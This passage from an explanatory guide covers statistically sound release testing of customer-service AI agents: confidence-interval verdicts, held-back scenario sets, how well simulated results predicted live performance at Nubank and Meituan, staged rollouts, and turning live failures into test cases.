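Bhardwaj uses three verdicts instead of two, which suits release decisions well. A version passes if its whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is unclear and the team needs more evidence. If the team compared only the average with the threshold, an agent whose true rate was exactly at the threshold would pass about half the time.

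If the team keeps adding runs until the interval clears the threshold, some bad versions will eventually pass by luck. It should instead plan one reserve batch in advance or use a sequential test. After every run, a sequential test compares how well an acceptable and an unacceptable pass rate explain the results so far, and it stops when one explains them better by a large enough margin. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

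The rule itself needs four parts.

A forbidden refund or a leak of private data should block the release, however good the other scores are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. A limit of zero such failures makes sense only with a fixed number of runs. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000, so a careless team could pass by testing less.

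**A threshold for each group.** The version has to meet separate limits for common, edge and high-risk cases.

To guard against worsening, the team should choose the largest drop it could accept, say 2 points, and require the whole interval for the difference between versions to lie above −2. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely find one. In the comparison of 200 scenarios, the interval started at −0.6, so the new version would pass.

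This caution also delays some good versions. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a rule that estimates the probability that a new version is at least 3 points worse. The rule releases the version if the probability is below 40%, blocks it at 80% or more, and sends anything in between to a person. It released fewer worse versions than a plain comparison of scores, but it also held up 24–49% of versions that were exactly as good as the current one.

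Staff should read every high-risk failure and a random sample of passes. If they find no serious fault in 60 passes, the rate of such faults among passes is below about 5% by the 3/n rule. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 11 minutes per episode, and at that pace 60 episodes take 11 hours.

The team should also test the release rule by entering the current version as if it were new, which shows how often the rule rejects an unchanged agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test of a model against itself. The rule should also reject a deliberately damaged version. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), the release check caught a damaged prompt that lowered policy compliance on customer-service tickets by 97 points. It also caught a subtler fault that caused an 8-point drop, which makes a more useful test.

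### Scenarios to hold back

If a team improves its prompt by reading failed scenarios, the prompt will come to fit those scenarios. Picking the highest-scoring of several prompts has the same effect, even if nobody reads the failures. For example, if 20 prompts each have an 80% chance of passing each of 50 scenarios, the best one will score about 90% by luck alone.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much an automatic prompt optimiser improved scores on tasks such as legal questions and privacy protection. The average gain was 7.9 points on the examples used to choose the prompt and 5.2 on unseen examples. In one experiment, accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when the optimiser had access to them and 73.4% when it did not.

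Tuning can make a customer-service agent worse. In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) divided the 114 shop tasks in τ²-bench into 20 for finding improvements, 20 for choosing between versions and 74 for one final test. GEPA, the method that Nubank used on its judges' prompts, lowered the agent's pass^4 in the final test by 4.7 points on average. A simpler method kept an edit only if it raised the score on the 20 tasks for choosing. Its results in the final test ranged from a gain of 23.0 points to a loss of 13.5. Without that test, all of those versions would have looked like improvements. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which also added checks around the tools, gained 14.9 points on average and never made the agent worse.

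A support team can use the same three-way split. All scenarios in a family belong in the same set, so that the 25-hour cancellation doesn't end up in the final test after the team has tuned the agent on the 23-hour one. The people tuning the agent should see only the scores from the final test, not the conversations. Once they have read a held-back scenario, it belongs in the tuning set and the team has to write a replacement. They learn a little even from the scores each time, so the team should use the final set for release candidates rather than daily experiments.

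### A filled-in decision table

Suppose an airline tests a new version of its agent on held-back scenarios. It runs 200 common requests and 100 edge cases four times each, and 300 different high-risk cases once each. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Check | Limit set in advance | Result | Verdict | If the version doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden writes, high-risk cases | None in 300 | 1 | Fail | Block the release; find and fix the cause |
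| Pass rate, high-risk cases | Above 90% | 95% (92 to 97) | Pass | Send the failing types of request to staff, or fix and retest |
| Pass rate, common requests | Above 90% | 94.5% (92 to 97) | Pass | Fix and retest |
| pass^4, common requests | Above 80% | 87% (82 to 92) | Pass | Look for scenarios with mixed results and unclear instructions |
| Pass rate, edge cases | Above 75% | 86% (81 to 91) | Pass | Check the policy for gaps, then fix and retest |
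| Change from current version, common requests | Above −2 points | +1.5 (−0.4 to +3.4) | Pass | Keep the current version |
| Change from current version, edge cases | Above −3 points | −1 (−5 to +3) | Unclear | Run the reserve batch; if still unclear, keep the current version |
| Episodes discarded for simulator faults | At most 5% for each version | 2% and 3% | Pass | Repair the simulator and rerun both versions |
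| Staff reading of 60 passes | No serious fault | 2 false promises | Fail | Correct the judge and regrade both versions |

The airline keeps the current version. The forbidden write alone would justify this decision, and the two false promises also cast doubt on the pass rates because the judge missed them. If every check had passed, the airline would have released the new version to a small share of live customers first.

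Fixing the forbidden write changes the agent, so the 299 clean high-risk runs no longer count towards the limit. The scenario that exposed the fault moves to the tuning set, and the repaired version needs to be tested on 300 high-risk cases that its developers haven't seen.

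## How well simulated results predict live performance

Suppose an agent passes 80% of simulated episodes and a new version passes 85%, but with live customers they handle 70% and 71% of conversations correctly. The simulated scores ranked the two versions correctly, but they overstated how well both versions perform and showed an improvement of 5 percentage points when the live improvement was 1. A company may use the level of performance to plan staffing, the ranking to choose a version, and the size of the improvement to decide whether a more expensive version is worth the money.

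Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's simulated score depends on which model plays the customer, which is good reason to distrust the absolute score. Simulation may still rank two versions of an agent correctly, because a simulator that is too easy may be too easy for both. The best evidence on customer service comes from Nubank and Meituan, which have published simulated and live results for the same agents. Both companies were reporting on their own systems, and Nubank's co-authors include staff of Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator Nubank used.

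### How Nubank screens new versions

Nubank uses simulation to decide which versions deserve a live test. Alcobaça and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The team states what a change should achieve, such as fewer unnecessary transfers to staff, and decides in advance what result would justify a live test.
2. It runs the current version in the simulator and keeps those episodes as the baseline.
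3. It runs each candidate with the same simulator settings and mix of requests.
4. The same LLM judges grade both sets. If the team adds a judge for the new behaviour, that judge grades the baseline too.
5. A candidate that meets the criterion goes to an A/B test, which assigns real customers at random to two versions. The team revises or drops the others.
6. The baseline changes only when a candidate has become the current version.

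Simulated testing is meant to find large differences and leave small ones to the live test. This is appropriate because results vary between runs. When Nubank ran one configuration six times, its average failure rate had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be meaningful. Some differences are far larger. For example, the model Nemotron-3-Super fetched the record it needed 16% of the time with reasoning off and 94% of the time with reasoning on.

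A hundred simulated conversations take under ten minutes. Nubank spent 212 days on ten versions of its Card Delivery agent and 22 days on five versions of its successor, so development was 4.8 times faster per version. The team had also learned from building the first agent, so simulation may not account for all of the speed-up. In their conference talk *Simulation-Maxxing*, Rajpal and Gupta (2026) put the speed-up at 20 times but gave no baseline.

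### Four versions of one agent

Nubank checked the simulator against four versions of Card Delivery that had already served customers. Five LLM judges graded 1,000 live and 250 simulated conversations per version. The table gives the average failure rate across the judges. The last column comes from the simpler simulator that Nubank built from two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Version | Main change | Live | Snowglobe | Two-model simulator |
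|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 with tools for delivery queries | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | Card selection, no repeat reissues | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | GPT-5.1 and new prompt rules | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 and tools for the address | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe's scores correlated with the live scores at 0.74. It correctly ranked version 4 first and version 2 last but swapped versions 1 and 3. This is weak evidence because there were only four versions. Of the 24 possible orders, four have at most one neighbouring pair swapped, so a random order would do at least this well one time in six. If the simulated and live scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about 26% of the time.

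Simply assuming that newer versions are better would also have put just one pair in the wrong order, but it would have missed that version 2 was worse than version 1, which Snowglobe detected.

Both simulators' scores differed from the live scores by about 5.7 points on average, but their rankings were very different. The two-model simulator's scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the live scores, and it ranked version 4, the best one, last, so a team that trusted it would have held back its best agent. Zhou and colleagues also found that a simulator can do well on one measure but not another. Of the six simulators they tested on 351 real sessions, the one that ranked agents best was not the one that behaved most like the users.

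Snowglobe did not reliably predict how much the failure rate would change between versions. From version 1 to version 2, the rate rose by 22.5 percentage points in simulation and 2.9 points live. From version 1 to version 4, it fell by 2.8 points in simulation and 11.1 points live.

The same judges graded both sets of conversations, so any kind of problem they overlook affects both sets of grades. Even perfect agreement would show only that simulated and live conversations get similar grades. Determining whether customers are better off requires measuring live outcomes.

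### From a simulated gain to a live one

Card Delivery's successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests. Nubank compared five versions of it in simulation, using an LLM judge to identify unnecessary customer transfers. The judge found them in 22.4% of the starting version's conversations. Three revisions were worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the fourth lowered the rate to 16.0%.

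In the live A/B test that followed, Card Management's self-service rate was 4.90 points higher than Card Delivery's (95% interval 4.08 to 5.71), and its tNPS was 36.69 points higher (32.81 to 40.57). These large differences don't confirm the improvement seen in simulation, because the live test didn't include the starting version that Card Management had beaten there. That version might also have beaten Card Delivery.

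The simulated improvement is itself uncertain. Nubank gives 250 simulated conversations per version for Card Delivery, and the Card Management percentages fit the same number, since they would correspond to 56 and 40 unnecessary transfers in 250. If that is right, the margin on the 6.4-point difference is

1.96 × √[(0.224 × 0.776 + 0.160 × 0.840) / 250] = 6.9 points,

and the true difference could be zero. With 500 conversations per version, the margin would be 4.9 points. The winner was also the best of four revisions, and Nubank had revised its prompt using simulated examples. Either could have flattered its score. The evidence against the two versions at 34.0% is stronger, because they were 11.6 points worse than the starting version, with a margin of 7.8. The screen gave Nubank better grounds for dropping those two than for expecting a particular gain from the winner.

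A later experiment comes closer to testing a single change. Nubank wanted to replace GPT-5.2 in Card Management with an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. It tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked Qwen3.5-122B with reasoning on. These were the simulated failure rates:

| What the judge checked | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
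| Gathering the right inputs | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Valid card reissue | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

Qwen had a worse plain average than GPT-5.2, at 20.9% against 17.2%. The team used the table to find where Qwen was weak, and revised the prompt to reduce the retrieval failures before going live. In the A/B test, the new model raised the self-service rate by 8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69). tNPS changed by −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55), so there was no clear difference in satisfaction. The 95th-percentile response time fell by 25%.

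Here the live test did compare the new model with the one it was meant to replace. The result supports using simulation to find and repair a candidate. It is weaker evidence that simulation predicts live performance, because the prompt changed after the screening in the table and Nubank published no simulated forecast of the 8.82 points. Nubank also reported a live test of only one of the open-weight configurations, so it is unknown whether the rejected ones would have done worse.

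### Versions that never went live

Gupta and colleagues compare offline scores with live results for a longer series of Card Delivery versions, V0 to V10. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers. Compared with V0, V8 and V10 had offline failure rates 20–25 points lower and the largest live gains, about 37 points of tNPS. V6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and take it as evidence that offline evaluation predicts live results.

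But Nubank had already used the offline scores to exclude unpromising variants, so the comparison can't show how many of those would have done well. Offline scores could correlate strongly with live results among the remaining variants even if the screening had wrongly rejected half of the good ones.

It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from simulation, since the offline evaluation used "real and/or simulated conversations". If the judges graded real conversations with the same version, their scores might match live satisfaction well even without simulated customers. Later versions also had more tools, including one that let the agent reissue a card itself, so almost any measure that improved with each release would have correlated with tNPS.

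A company can check whether simulated tests are rejecting good versions of an agent by occasionally giving a small share of live traffic to a version that narrowly missed the passing threshold. It should do this only with versions that had no serious failures in testing, such as forbidden changes to data.

### Six versions at Meituan

Jiang and colleagues report offline and live results for all six versions of Meituan's food-delivery agent. Each version served some customers while GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wanted to replace, served the rest. Satisfaction is the share of ratings that were four or five stars. The error rate comes from the separate inspection of the same simulated episodes, and the combined score is Meituan's release score.

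| Version | Simulated cases passed | Episodes with an error | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

Between V0 and V5, the pass rate rose by only 1.1 points, or about six cases out of 559, while satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 rose by 6.3 points. A team that looked only at the pass rate would have kept V3, which still trailed GPT-5.4 in live use. The error rate found by inspecting the episodes fell by more than two thirds, an improvement that the pass rate mostly didn't reflect.

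None of the offline scores predicted the live results precisely. Calculated from the table, the correlation with live satisfaction is 0.52 for the pass rate, −0.63 for the error rate and 0.71 for the combined score. With six versions, even the 0.71 correlation has a p-value of about 0.11. The combined score rises with every version, but Meituan's release rule doesn't allow it to fall, so assuming that newer versions are better would have predicted the live ranking equally well.

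The offline tests seem to have failed to predict V1's live performance. V1 met the offline release rule because both of its offline scores were better than V0's, yet live satisfaction fell from 4.57 points below GPT-5.4 with V0 to 8.02 points below with V1. This could be chance, since few customers left ratings in the early periods. V0's gap had a p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If V1's gap had the same standard error, the 3.45-point drop has a margin of error of about 5.8 points.

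V5's final lead over GPT-5.4 is just as uncertain. Its p-value of 0.47 implies a confidence interval from about −3 to +6 points, so Jiang and colleagues claim parity rather than a win. The 6.3-point improvement since V0 has a margin of error almost the same size as the improvement itself. Meituan has not yet measured how closely its simulated customers resemble real ones, so it is hard to tell whether a better simulator would have predicted these results more accurately.

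### Offline scores that pointed the wrong way

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study at Meta, found clearer cases of offline tests failing to predict live results. It checked 489 offline comparisons against 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant. The live measure was user engagement, which is a poor guide to whether a support agent solved a problem, and the main test used fixed conversations without a simulated user. But few companies have published so many predictions alongside the outcomes.

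The offline score came from a classifier that estimated how likely a user was to return within six hours. In one batch of five experiments, the score got the direction of the difference wrong in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability tiers. In the next batch, the direction was wrong in 31 of 113 comparisons.

Meta had already fitted a correction to earlier experiments, using the classifier score and three other facts known before launch, including the difference in tier. The corrected score produced no wrong-direction predictions in either batch. Most of the benefit came from including the tier difference. When both models were in the same tier, the uncorrected score also produced none in the second batch, and the correction brought no clear gain. A support team could run into a similar problem if it switches to a different model after its offline score has worked well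 for prompt changes.

In a side experiment, simulated users made offline predictions somewhat more accurate. The experiment measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of offline predictions that were right with the share of real changes they caught. Letting a simulated user continue each conversation for three turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, while eight turns raised it only to 76.2%. On a broader set of experiments, three turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range of −6.7 to 23.7.

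Li and colleagues' way of keeping score is easy to copy. Before each live test, the team records the simulated difference between the two versions and its interval. Afterwards, it adds the live difference and sorts the prediction into one of these cells:

| | Live: clearly better | Live: unclear | Live: clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated: clearly better** | Right | Unconfirmed | Wrong direction |
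| **Simulated: unclear** | Missed | No call | Missed |
| **Simulated: clearly worse** | Wrong direction | Unconfirmed | Right |

Nubank's four Card Delivery versions make six pairs, and all six differ clearly in the live data. By the published intervals, Snowglobe's simulations showed a clear difference in the correct direction for four pairs and no clear difference for the other two. One of those two was versions 1 and 3, which the simulations ranked in the wrong order, but by only 0.7 points with a margin of error of 2.9. Three of the four correct results involve version 2, so the comparison mostly shows that Snowglobe could identify one bad version.

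A company can check a simulator against its past A/B tests by running the same pairs of versions in the simulator and comparing the results with the live ones. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a single A/B test of a change to an online shop's recommendations. The paper's own simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, came closest to the live effect. Because a simulator could match one test by luck, a support team should replay several, including some that the new version lost.

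### Releasing in stages

Simulated scores can be wrong, so a new version should start with a small share of customers. Nubank begins at 1–5% of traffic, watches the self-service rate, transactional Net Promoter Score, escalations and errors, and then raises the share. Meituan requires a person to approve a full release and keeps the previous version as a fallback.

Releasing a new version to a small share of customers at first limits the harm it can do, but also yields less data about how well it performs. Suppose an airline has 25,000 customer-service conversations a week, and about 60% of customers finish without help from staff. Customers who don't get the new version get the old one.

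| Share on the new version | Conversations in a week | Margin on the difference in self-service rate | Failure rate ruled out by a week without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | ±6.1 points | Above 1.2% |
| 5% | 1,250 | ±2.8 points | Above 0.24% |
| 25% | 6,250 | ±1.4 points | Above 0.05% |
| 50% | 12,500 | ±1.2 points | Above 0.02% |

In the first week, the airline can detect a broken tool or a surge in transfers, but random variation could hide a gain as large as Card Management's 4.90 points. The last column uses the 3/n rule and assumes that a reliable check, such as code that looks for forbidden writes, covers every conversation. If 1% of conversations are high-risk, the first week will include only two or three of them, so a week without incidents can't make up for missing high-risk scenarios in the simulated test.

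Satisfaction takes longer to measure because few customers answer surveys. In the Card Management test, Nubank had about 27,800 observations for the self-service rate, with a margin of 0.8 points, but only about 2,000 for tNPS, its satisfaction measure, with a margin of 3.9 points.

The old version has to keep running throughout the live test. At Meituan, satisfaction with both agents changed from one period to the next as the requests, policies and surrounding software changed. In a before-and-after comparison, those changes in satisfaction would have looked like effects of the new version. It is also better to randomize by customer than by conversation, so that someone who comes back about the same problem gets the same version.

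The airline should decide before launch what would stop the rollout. For example, it might return all customers to the old version at once after a single forbidden refund, but only delay the next stage if the self-service rate dips. It should also check the results for each type of request separately. Meituan's V5 was 5.87 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on complaints about food quality but 3.29 points behind on refunds and compensation. These figures come from few ratings, but a shortfall like the one on refunds would be a good reason to read those conversations before expanding the rollout.

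### Turning live failures into scenarios

Gupta and colleagues describe two loops for improving an agent. In the fast one, the team finds a failure in an offline test, fixes the responsible part of the prompt, and tests again. In the slow one, the team uses live results to find problems the offline test may have missed, such as a group of customers who are consistently less satisfied. The team can then turn these findings into test scenarios.

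1. **Confirm the failure from the records.** A low rating isn't enough, because a customer may be angry about a late courier rather than the agent.
2. **Find the cause.** Jiang and colleagues separate the model's own errors from faults in the instructions, the tools and the surrounding software. They train the model only on its own errors, so that it doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.
3. **Rebuild the case in the simulator** and run the same version several times. If it fails there too, the test set was missing a scenario. If it always passes, the simulated customer or the mocked tools probably differ from the live ones in some way that matters, and the team should fix that first.
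4. **Derive the expected result from the current policy**, which may have changed since the conversation took place.
5. **Put the rebuilt scenario in the tuning set**, not the held-back one. Meituan likewise keeps the failures it trains on apart from its test cases.
6. **Limit near-copies.** A few problems account for many live failures. When Meituan selects training examples, it typically keeps at most two for each recurring situation in which customers repeatedly ask for a human.

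The team should report results for these scenarios separately. If it adds them to the common requests, the pass rate will fall even though the agent hasn't changed, and the combined set will no longer reflect ordinary traffic.

Live failures also show only the mistakes of versions that have already served customers, under policies already in force. When a policy changes, Meituan generates a new set of simulated cases from the new policy text and keeps the set fixed, so that every candidate version faces the same cases. The current version has to run on those cases too.
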